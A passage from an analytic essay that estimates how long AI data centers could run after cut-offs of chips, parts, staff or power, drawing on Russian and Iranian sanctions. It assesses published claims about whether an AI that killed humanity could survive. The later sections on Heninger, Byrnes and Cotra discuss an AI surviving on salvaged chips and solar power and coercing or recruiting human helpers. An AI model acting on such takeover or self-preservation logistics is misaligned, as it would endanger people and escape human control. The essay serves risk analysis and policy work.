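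Applying a young fleet's failure rate to old machines overstates how long the site would last. With a constant failure rate of 1% a year and no wear-out, the example site would stay above 90% for 13 years after a chip cut-off instead of 44 months, and above 50% for 72 years instead of seven. If the GPUs were already five years old at the cut-off, the 44 months would shrink to 18.

*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) shows how unevenly GPUs can age. Of 19,319 GPUs installed in the Titan supercomputer before 2016, 4,220 failed during its nearly seven years of service. Lost connections were most common when GPUs were about 3.5 years old. Memory errors peaked at about the same age and again later, which suggests two separate causes. The study excludes GPUs installed from 2016 onward because they failed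 through different mechanisms, and combining the two groups would be misleading. An estimate for a site with several generations of chip should likewise use a separate failure curve for each generation.

**Ignoring what operators can do makes the estimate too short.** If nobody salvages parts or regroups GPUs after a parts cut-off, each dead GPU disables a whole server, and the central estimate falls from 26 months to eight. An unstaffed hall could also keep running after its second CDU fails, typically around month 18, so treating that failure as the end is a similar mistake. About 30% of the servers would be dead by then, and the other four CDUs could cool all the rest.

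Lowering the chips' power can help even more, but only if the owner accepts less output. Suppose a power cap cuts output by 10% and halves the rate of wear-out. After a chip cut-off, the site would stay above 50% of full output for 153 months instead of 84, but it would fall below 90% almost as soon as the spare servers ran out.

**Treating full capacity as the only useful level.** In the central parts case, the site delivers its full output for only six or seven months, but it stays above 90% for 26 months and above 50% for 73. A threshold also says nothing about how much work the site does in total. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates this for satellites that nobody can repair. If a fleet loses a constant share *h* of its capacity each year for *T* years, the work it does, as a share of what it would have done without losses, is

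(1 − e^(−*hT*)) / (*hT*).

A fleet that loses 10% of its capacity a year falls below 90% after about a year, but over five years it does 79% of the work of a fleet that never fails. A fleet that loses 20% a year still does 63% over the same period.

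## What sanctioned economies show

The example site, which stays above 90% of capacity for 26 months after a parts cut-off, is hypothetical. The nearest real cases are countries under sanctions. Russia lost most of its Western suppliers of computers and aircraft parts after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Iran's airlines have operated under American sanctions for most of the time since 1979. Middlemen kept supplying both countries, so neither case shows how fast machines fail when nothing arrives.

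### Russia's data centers in 2022

Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, stopped sales to Russia in March 2022 and decided that June to leave. It also suspended its licenses and services there. In January 2023 it destroyed about $23 million of stock in Russia, mostly spare parts, according to Evertiq's *Cisco leaves Russia*. The Russian company ICL Services now offers repairs to customers who have lost support from Dell EMC, HPE, IBM, NetApp or Fujitsu. Amazon's cloud business has refused new Russian customers since March 2022, The Record reports, and Microsoft later withdrew access to its cloud. Russia therefore lost nearly all support from these companies, but only some of its supply of parts and chips.

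OODA Loop's *Russia Faces IT Crisis With Only Two Months of Data Storage Capacity* describes a meeting on March 9, 2022, within weeks of new sanctions, between Russia's digital ministry and large owners of computing power, including Sber and Rostelecom. Officials feared that the country could run out of storage and server capacity in under two months, according to Stratfor's *Russia* (2022).

They expected the existing machines to fill up, not to break. Russian companies were leaving foreign clouds, and one domestic provider said requests had tripled in a week, according to ICT.Moscow's *Russian Companies Massively Switch to Russian Cloud Services* (2022). The ministry freed some capacity by suspending a rule that made telecom operators expand their storage every year, according to Fudzilla's *Russia will run out of data storage in two months* (2022). Russia could also have taken over equipment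 that Western companies had left behind. An analyst in Blocks and Files' *Could Russia plug the cloud gap with abandoned Western tech?* doubted that this could work within two or three months, partly because the former owners might have disabled the equipment.

Russia's commercial data centers didn't run out of capacity. The research firm iKS-Consulting counts their rack spaces. The figures up to 2023 come from its *Коммерческие дата-центры РФ 2023* (2023), and the last two come from IXcellerate's *Russian data center market* (2025).

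| End of year | Rack spaces | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 48,500 | 10% |
| 2021 | 52,600 | 8% |
| 2022 | 58,300 | 11% |
| 2023 (estimate) | 70,300 | 21% |
| 2024 | 81,200 | 16% |
| 2025 (forecast) | 85,800 | 6% |

In the first year of sanctions, the market beat IXcellerate's (2022) forecast of at least 55,700 rack spaces. Rack spaces hold servers, but the count doesn't show how many servers were installed or working, so it is better evidence about construction than about how long data centers can keep working.

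Sanctions also explain only part of the slowdown in 2025. The head of one data center group said Russia had been short of capacity since 2017, according to Interfax's *Shortage of corporate data center capacity in Russia seen growing* (2025). TechCentral.ie's *Russia shuts down 38 data centres due to energy crisis* (2026) attributes the suspension of 38 planned data centers over three years to expensive loans and a lack of electricity. Its headline wrongly implies that these sites were already operating.

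### How servers and parts kept arriving

Much Western equipment reached Russia as parallel imports, genuine goods that traders bring in without the manufacturer's permission. Russia legalized these imports in 2022. *Cisco ended operations in Russia, but its gear allegedly being shipped* (Rogers, 2022) describes a purportedly leaked customs database that shows about 500 shipments of Cisco equipment entering Russia in August 2022, mostly from China, with some from Switzerland, the Netherlands and the United States.

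The age of Russian servers also suggests that supplies continued. OCS's *Корпоративные парки серверов и СХД в 2025 году* (2025), a distributor's survey of 173 Russian companies, found that the average age of their servers and storage in spring 2025 was under three years at 34% of companies, three to five years at 49% and more than five years at 17%. The 34% must have bought much of their equipment after the Western vendors left. The survey covered only companies that had bought servers or storage in 2024, so it probably makes Russian equipment look younger than it is.

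Russian products replaced some Western ones. Three-quarters of the companies that OCS surveyed had bought Russian-made servers or storage in 2024, but at 54% of companies these made up less than a quarter of the equipment. Russia's prime minister has said the country produces more than half of the server and storage equipment it needs, according to Computer Weekly's *In conflict*. www1.ru's *Russian Server Market Drops by 15%* (2025) puts domestic makers' market share at 43% and their prices 30% above those of foreign servers, including Chinese ones. The true share is probably lower, because some sellers pass off foreign servers as Russian. Russian makers also depend on imports. Most companies in OCS's survey used servers with Intel or AMD processors, and Russian-designed processors had not got past pilot projects.

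Supplies were still reaching Russia in late 2026. Companies on one Russian trading platform made 16.7% more purchases of servers and UPS units in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, according to Kommersant's *В 2026 году закупки серверов выросли на 16,7%* (2026).

Russian buyers paid more for data center services and had less reason to trust the parts they bought. Prices for renting data center space rose by 13% in Moscow and 17% in St. Petersburg, according to www1.ru's *Data center service prices in Moscow and St. Petersburg increased by 13–17%* (2025). Cloud prices rose by 5–15% on average in 2025, and by up to 40% for some services, which www1.ru (2026) attributes partly to more expensive memory and loans. The repair company K2Tech estimates that 18.2% of server and storage parts on the Russian market were counterfeit by the end of 2025, and nearly 80% in some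 segments (www1.ru, *Russian IT Market Hit by Wave of "Fake Hardware"*, 2026). The most common fakes were parts for Dell EMC, Lenovo and Cisco equipment. Counterfeiters would have little reason to make these parts unless many of those machines were still in use, almost four years after Cisco suspended its licenses and services.

If middlemen could supply replacements for half of the parts that failed for good, the example site would stay above 90% of capacity for about three and a half years instead of 26 months. If they could supply four-fifths, it would stay above 90% for almost six years. Both estimates assume that the replacements work as well as the originals. If 18.2% of them were useless fakes, the second estimate would fall to just under four and a half years.

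### Breakdowns from late 2025

Widespread breakdowns reportedly began in the second half of 2025, about three and a half years after the invasion. Experts told the news outlet RBC that accidents had risen sharply in data centers built 10 to 15 years ago and had affected 20% of Russia's commercial sites (www1.ru, 2026). The problem was mainly aging engineering equipment, especially at small sites. The experts blamed the departure of foreign vendors, empty warehouses and trouble with parallel imports, but also owners who had saved money on maintenance.

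These sites would have needed new batteries, capacitors and cooling parts by now even without sanctions. "Affected" also covers everything from one failed unit to a full shutdown, so the 20% does not measure lost output. Sber and RTK-DC, two of the largest operators, said they had no such problems. RTK-DC had found substitutes for foreign equipment, and in September 2026 it began modernizing the engineering plant across its data centers without shutting them down, according to ServerNews' *РТК-ЦОД запустил программу комплексной модернизации дата-центров без влияния на SLA клиентов* (2026). Smaller operators may have to rely on repairs. Maslov and Semenov (2026), in *Renovation method as a means of maintaining the required level*, describe renovating old UPS units to keep them in service.

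Other figures suggest the same thing but are hard to interpret. Requests to K2Tech to repair or service corporate network equipment more than doubled in 2025, according to ComNews' *В российских компаниях вдвое выросло количество сервисных обращений по сетевой инфраструктуре* (2026). K2Tech attributes the increase to worn-out Western equipment, but also to the spread of Russian equipment and more complicated systems. Requests may also have increased because K2Tech won customers from manufacturers that left Russia.

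A security company examined 66,395 devices and found outdated firmware on 34% of the systems that control power and cooling in Russian data centers, according to ServerNews' *Более трети систем управления инфраструктурой российских ЦОД работают на уязвимом ПО* (2026). Withdrawn support may be one reason, though owners often neglect updates they could easily get. The outdated systems were still running, which fits the expectation that a lack of updates makes machines easier to attack long before it stops them from working.

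Russian outages since October 2026 are weak evidence about wear, because Ukrainian drones hit several large Sber and Yandex data centers that month. The sites had about 11% of Russia's data center capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* (2026) reports that Yandex had regularly practiced running without one of its six data centers, but the drones hit three.

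The slow repairs may not be due to sanctions. Amazon can buy whatever it needs, but Meduza also reports that six months after Iranian attacks, the company had not finished recovering data from two groups of data centers in the United Arab Emirates. The strikes in Russia pushed cloud servers there to 90% of capacity, according to *Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers* (Udinmwen, 2026), which used up spare capacity that operators would otherwise have had for ordinary failures. In November 2026 President Putin ordered private data center owners to reserve a tenth of their space and capacity for the state (Meduza, *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%*, 2026).

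### Russian airlines

Aviation offers a more direct measure of output, because airlines report how many passengers they carry. At the start of 2022, Russian airlines had about 1,100 passenger aircraft. By the government's count, about 740 of these were foreign-built, mostly by Boeing and Airbus, and they carried around 95% of passengers. Western governments then banned the sale of aircraft, parts and maintenance to Russia and told leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines. Russia put more than 400 leased jets on its own register and kept flying them.

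Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022, 105 million in 2023 and 112 million in 2024. The fall in 2022 came largely from closed foreign airspace and the risk that other countries would seize the leased jets. Almost three years after the cut-off, a lack of parts had not noticeably reduced total traffic.

Russian airlines got parts from middlemen and from their own aircraft. Customs records that Reuters examined show that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts reached the airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, through countries including Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates. That is about $1.6 million for each foreign-built aircraft. By August 2022 Aeroflot was taking apart a nearly new Airbus A350 for parts. The government had advised airlines to strip some jets so that the others could fly until at least the end of 2025. It also authorized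 Russian companies to do repairs that had previously needed the manufacturers' approval.

Officials have since forecast that the Western fleet will last longer. In 2022 the government planned for Russian-built aircraft to make up 81% of the fleet by 2030, but factories fell far behind schedule. In 2025 the head of the aviation authority expected only 109 foreign-built aircraft to retire by 2030, or about 15% of the number in 2022. Officials have a reason to sound confident, but the fleet has so far lasted at least as long as they first hoped.

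The newest jets did much worse than average. By late 2024, about half of Russia's 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets were grounded, according to Russian press reports. Many have a Pratt & Whitney engine with a manufacturing defect that grounded aircraft worldwide. Russian airlines couldn't send their engines to the maker for inspection and rebuilding, as airlines elsewhere could, though often after a long wait. Older A320s kept flying because their engines have been in service for decades and many more workshops and parts dealers handle them.

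The effect on safety is harder to measure. The exile newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe counted 161 incidents in Russian civil aviation in the year to November 2023 and 208 in the following year, an increase of 29%, while passenger numbers rose by only about 6%. Newspaper counts depend on what gets reported, and most of these incidents hurt nobody. The deadliest Russian airline crash between 2022 and 2025 killed 48 people in an An-24, a Soviet-built aircraft from 1976. In 2021, before the sanctions, officials had extended its permitted life to 2036.

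### Iran's airlines

Iran's airline fleet declined over around 40 years of sanctions. By the early 2020s, its airliners were more than 25 years old on average, and an official of the country's airline association said that over half the fleet was grounded, largely for lack of parts and engines. Those figures predate the 2026 war. The sanctions were not equally strict throughout. The United States allowed sales of some safety-related parts in 2014, and after the nuclear agreement took effect in 2016, Iran received three new Airbus jets and 13 smaller ATR turboprops before American sanctions returned in 2018.

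Iranian airlines also bought used aircraft through third countries. In 2015 Mahan Air obtained nine Airbus jets with the help of an Iraqi airline, and in 2025 five old Boeing 777s reportedly reached Iran via Cambodia. The size of the fleet therefore depends on how many aircraft Iran could smuggle in as well as how long its original ones lasted.

Sanctions can't explain all of Iran's many fatal plane crashes. In 2018 an ATR turboprop hit a mountain, killing all 66 people on board. It had returned to service only months earlier, after being grounded for about seven years for lack of parts, but investigators mainly blamed the crew. In 2009, 168 people died in the crash of a Russian-built Tupolev, a type that depends much less on American suppliers.

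Iran's air force is a closer match for a sealed-off site. It received 79 American F-14 fighters before the 1979 revolution. No other foreign country ever operated the F-14, and the United States shredded many of its own retired ones to keep the parts away from Iran. More than 40 years later, Iran could still fly some of its F-14s, though outside estimates of how many vary widely.

### How far the comparison holds

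| Case | How long full operation lasted | How output fell | Leakage | Cost in money and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian data centers | About 3.5 years before widespread breakdowns reportedly began | No measured national fall before the drone strikes | Western, Chinese and disguised foreign equipment | Higher prices and many fake parts |
| Russian airlines | Almost 3 years or more, judged by traffic | About half of the newest Airbus model grounded by late 2024 | At least $1.2 billion of parts in 14 months | Stripped jets, more reported incidents |
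| Iranian airlines | Unclear, because the sanctions varied | Over half the fleet grounded after about 40 years | Used jets, smuggled parts and some legal sales | Very old aircraft, and crashes with mixed causes |

Aircraft are much easier to maintain than accelerators after a cut-off. Manufacturers design aircraft for repeated overhaul, and thousands of similar ones fly elsewhere, so retired jets supply a large market in used parts. Accelerators are sealed modules from a few makers. China's repair trade can fix some of their boards, but probably not a failed memory stack inside the package. The grounded A320neos are a better guide to accelerators in this respect than the rest of Russia's fleet, because they were new, only the maker could properly fix the engine, and a shared defect disabled many of them within three years.

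In other ways, data centers are easier to keep running than airliners. Airlines must inspect or replace many parts after a fixed number of hours or flights, even if nothing seems wrong, while a data center can run a GPU until it fails. A jet can't safely take off without an essential part, but a rack with one dead GPU can usually keep working, and software can move the interrupted job to another machine. Operators can also take risks with old or secondhand chips that no airline should take with an engine, because a failed GPU doesn't endanger lives.

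Russia's data centers are a closer comparison, but they mostly contain ordinary servers. The Russian figures don't include failure rates for AI accelerators or liquid-cooled racks, so these cases can't confirm the estimates for the example site. Russia lost manufacturers' support more completely than it lost access to parts, yet its large operators were still running normally more than three years later. This suggests that machines don't stop soon after manufacturers withdraw support.

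A whole country also has more ways to smuggle chips than one closely watched company does, but a single site needs few chips to keep running. If 1% of its 100,000 GPUs fail each year, it needs 125 eight-GPU servers a year to replace them. To grow fourfold in a year, as OpenAI recently did, it would need 37,500 servers, or 300 times as many. An embargo that stops most smuggling could therefore end a project's growth and still let through enough chips to replace the failed ones. Russia's AI companies were already struggling to get chips for expansion before the drone strikes, The Moscow Times reports, while the country's existing data centers kept running.

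## Judging the estimates already published

Most public claims about how long AI could run without human support come from debates about whether an AI that killed everyone could survive afterward. They assume that the AI loses both its workers and its power stations, whereas Russia and Iran kept theirs under sanctions. The claims range from days to decades, mainly because of different assumptions about electricity and how much computing power the AI would need.

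### Heninger's argument that killing everyone would be suicide

In 2022 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth dropping dead within the same second. Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts replies that the AI would then stop working too, because people run the power plants and make the parts that keep the grid working. GPUs last about 5–7 years, and replacing them takes a worldwide supply chain that relies partly on engineers' unwritten knowledge.

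Heninger argues that even a clever AI couldn't be sure of learning to do all this itself without practice, and that people would notice it practicing chipmaking or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI would also find it hard to manipulate the necessary workers, because there are so many of them in so many countries. Heninger assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so needs to survive. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, a researcher at the think tank RAND similarly lists operating independently after society collapses as one of four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity.

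Heninger's GPU lifetime is reasonable but a little short. In the worked estimate, the central inputs leave 89% of GPUs working at age five, 73% at age seven and half at almost nine. These figures assume the site has power and staff. With power but no staff, the example site falls below 90% of capacity after seven months, long before most of its GPUs wear out. Without power it stops at once, so Heninger's argument depends mainly on whether the grid keeps supplying power.

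### How long the grid would last unattended

The most detailed estimate is in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, from the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope. SDStaff Una, an engineer with experience in power plant control rooms, went through the main types of power plant in the United States and Canada.

| Plant | Nobody in the control room | Operators present, but no fuel deliveries |
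|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours | 45–60 days, or six months or more at reduced output |
| Gas | 1–3 days, until pipeline pressure falls | About as long, unless others keep the wells and pipelines working |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |

Coal plants stop first because they need someone to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. They also need bulldozers to push coal onto conveyors, and their indoor bunkers hold only about 8 to 24 hours' worth of coal.

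The grid would fail sooner than its most durable plants, because losing some plants can disconnect others. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants went down within a few hours even though operators were trying to keep them running. The operators' quick work kept almost 6,000 megawatts running in western New York. If nobody were working, SDStaff Una expects scattered blackouts within 4–6 hours and most of the United States and Canada to be without power within 24.

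This estimate is one engineer's guess for a humorous column, though the nuclear industry's blog called it "an excellent basic primer" (NEI Nuclear Notes' *Truth Buried in Humor* (2005)). It is also at least as old as Boing Boing's *How long would AC power work after global zombiefication?* (2004), which linked to it when coal supplied about half of American electricity. Gas has since replaced much of that coal, and gas plants can run unattended for longer, so the power might now last a few days, but probably not months.

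A typical AI data center would stop within about a week of everyone's death, even with its backup diesel. Heninger is therefore right about today's data centers, although they would run out of electricity years before they ran out of working GPUs.

### Could some power plants run for months?

Some people object that nuclear and hydroelectric plants can run unattended for weeks or months, and that solar panels and radioisotope generators, which make electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium, last indefinitely.

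This is plausible for some hydroelectric plants. For nuclear plants, the claim is probably based on how long the fuel lasts rather than how long the plant can run without operators. A reactor can typically go 500 days between refuelings, but the operators SDStaff Una consulted expected an unattended one to last perhaps a few days to a week. Reactors also normally shut down if they lose the grid. Radioisotope generators last for decades but produce very little power. The one on NASA's Perseverance rover produced about 110 watts at launch, so a four-GPU server in a GB200 rack would need about 60 of them.

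The objection is stronger if the AI can operate the plants. An AI could respond to alarms, disconnect failing parts of the grid and reserve the remaining power for itself. Hydroelectric plants are the easiest to run this way, since some already have no operators on site, but they still need people. Water Power Magazine's *Beyond automation* describes a plan to cut a plant's operators to zero. The plan would still have 12 people at a remote control center and train the maintenance staff to run the plant locally.

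A reactor would be harder for an AI to run, because its controls are normally isolated from outside networks. If the AI managed it and nothing broke, the fuel would last about eight months on average, starting from a random point in a 500-day fuel cycle. That is close to the seven months that an unstaffed data center stays above 90% of capacity. The combination would fail as soon as either needed a repair the AI couldn't do.

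### Byrnes's salvaged chips and solar panels

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Heninger's AI Impacts post never considers the problem from the AI's perspective and so misses obvious partial remedies. He suggests starting by asking what a person with some influence, such as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company, could do to help an AI keep running without people. Someone in that job could order solar panels, batteries and spare servers without attracting much attention. Heninger's point that people would notice the AI's preparations applies much better to making chips than to buying this equipment.

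*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses scenarios in which an AI becomes superintelligent within days to months using very little computing hardware. In response, a critic argued that the machines an AI depends on would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry, and that power would be gone within two weeks at most.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which everyone dies, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on one chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from nearby houses and eventually from data centers, and each new chip runs another copy of the AI. The robots also build and repair other robots with salvaged parts. Solar cells can work for 30 years, and Byrnes says GPUs reportedly last for decades, especially if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust.

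Much of the dispute was about electricity. The critic had not realized that the solar panel was assumed to work independently of the grid. Given that assumption, the critic agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

Solar power works well for a few chips. If panels produce 20% of their rated output on average, a gaming GPU that draws 400 watts around the clock needs about two kilowatts of panels, or roughly five, plus a battery for the night. Many home systems switch off when the grid fails, but a competent electrical engineer could rewire them. A site with 100,000 of the newest GPUs draws about 300 megawatts and would need 1,500 megawatts of panels, or about 3.5 million. Two robots couldn't install that many in time to keep the site running, but they could restart part of it later.

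Whether the chips would last for decades depends on how many the AI needs. Suppose it needs 1,000 of the example site's 100,000 GPUs, and has power and a way to do repairs. If it ran all of them continuously, the last 1,000 would still be working after about 12 and a half years. It could do much better by running 1,000 at a time and storing the rest. The stored GPUs would then run out after

*t* = ln(1 + *sN*/*c*) / *s*,

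where *N* is the number in storage, *s* is the share that spoils there each year and *c* is the number that die in use each year. If GPUs last seven more years in use and half of those in storage spoil every 20 years, *N* is 99,000, *s* is 0.035 and *c* is 143, which gives about 90 years. The spoilage rate is a guess, since nobody has stored modern GPUs for that long.

The estimate for the robots is more doubtful. Suppose each robot has 30 motors, one of which breaks every week, and no new motors arrive. Even if every working motor could be salvaged from broken robots and reused, half of all the motors would be dead in about five months. If each robot broke only one motor a year, it would take 21 years. The thought experiment also assumes that a single chip can run an AI as capable as a brilliant person, but large models such as DeepSeek V3 need many more.

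The salvaged equipment would also have to last until the AI could make new chips and robots. The critic had earlier suggested that producing robots again might take 300 to 3,000 years, far longer than even the 90-year stock would last. Byrnes thinks a minimal chip industry could be much simpler than today's. For example, it could draw circuits with electron beams, which is too slow for commercial mass production but needs much simpler machines. Failure rates can't be used to estimate how long it would take to build such an industry.

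### How many people an AI population needs

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, asks when AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if everyone died, which is a stricter test than survival. She points out that they could at first make more copies without new hardware by making their software more efficient. If the number of copies each GPU could run doubled every year, a site that lost half its GPUs in 34 months could then run about 3.6 times as many copies as at the start. Cotra expects such improvements to run out eventually.

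Cotra and Lee also discuss the easier question of how many people it would take to sustain a population of AIs. Cotra thinks it could eventually take only thousands, who would work alongside millions of robots and do the odd jobs left over in almost fully automated factories.

Lee expects the number of people an AI needs to be far higher, probably tens of millions. He thinks robots may do 99% of many jobs but still need a person nearby for the rest, and those jobs are spread around the world. For example, someone would have to be on site to mine a resource in Chile, cut timber or repair cables on telephone poles. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. She wants researchers to track the number because once it falls to thousands, an AI might be able to coerce or recruit enough helpers.

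These figures include the people who make new chips and everything those chips require. Running the existing chips takes far fewer people. If the world's AI data centers drew 50 gigawatts (a round figure for illustration), they would need about 12,500 to 55,000 staff at the ratios for large new campuses. Grid workers and fuel suppliers would add many more. But a one-gigawatt site with its own power plant might run for years with a few thousand people if it had stocked enough parts and fuel. An AI that only needed time to prepare for self-sufficiency could therefore depend on a much smaller group than the one in Cotra and Lee's present-day estimate.

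### Claims about halting chip production

Policy proposals mostly concern cutting off the supply of new chips. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty published by the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, says that AI chips typically have a life cycle of only a few years. It uses this to justify looser limits on selling chips than on selling the machines that make them.

"A few years" is too short for a country that can't replace its GPUs, though it matches how often companies upgrade theirs. With the central inputs, if a country bought new GPUs and then left the treaty, about half of them would still work after almost nine years, assuming it could still get other parts. The treaty's distinction between chips and chipmaking machines still makes sense, because the machines can keep producing new chips.

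A worldwide halt would also take effect slowly, because most of the world's AI chips are new. If the stock triples every year, two-thirds of the chips are less than a year old. Under the central GPU inputs, the world would still have 90% of its AI chips just under four years after production stopped, and half after almost eight. Knaan Harpaz is therefore right in *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026) that a halt would prevent the next generation of training runs without stopping current operations. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* adds that the longer governments wait, the more chips will already be in use.

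Some proposals allow for this by dealing with existing chips separately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out ways to find and monitor existing chips.

### The claims compared

| Claim | Grade of cut-off | Power | Output threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heninger: an AI that killed everyone would doom itself | Staff | Public grid | Any output | Right for today's sites, because of electricity rather than GPU life |
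| Byrnes's critic: power fails within two weeks, equipment within weeks or months | Staff | Public grid | Enough to keep industry going | Right about power for most sites, too short for computers |
| Nuclear and hydroelectric plants run for weeks or months | Staff | Individual plants | Any output | Possible for some hydroelectric plants, too long for unattended reactors |
| Byrnes: an AI could survive on salvage | Staff, with robots doing the repairs | Solar panels | One capable AI | Plausible for power and chips, doubtful for today's robots and models |
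| Cotra and Lee: today's AIs need tens of millions of people | None | Public grid | A lasting AI population | Plausible for making new chips, far too high for running one site for a few years |
| If Anyone Builds It: chips last a few years | Chips | Public grid | Not stated | About right for 90% of capacity, too short for 50% |
| Knaan Harpaz: a production halt leaves current operations running | Chips | Public grid | Current workloads | Right for several years |
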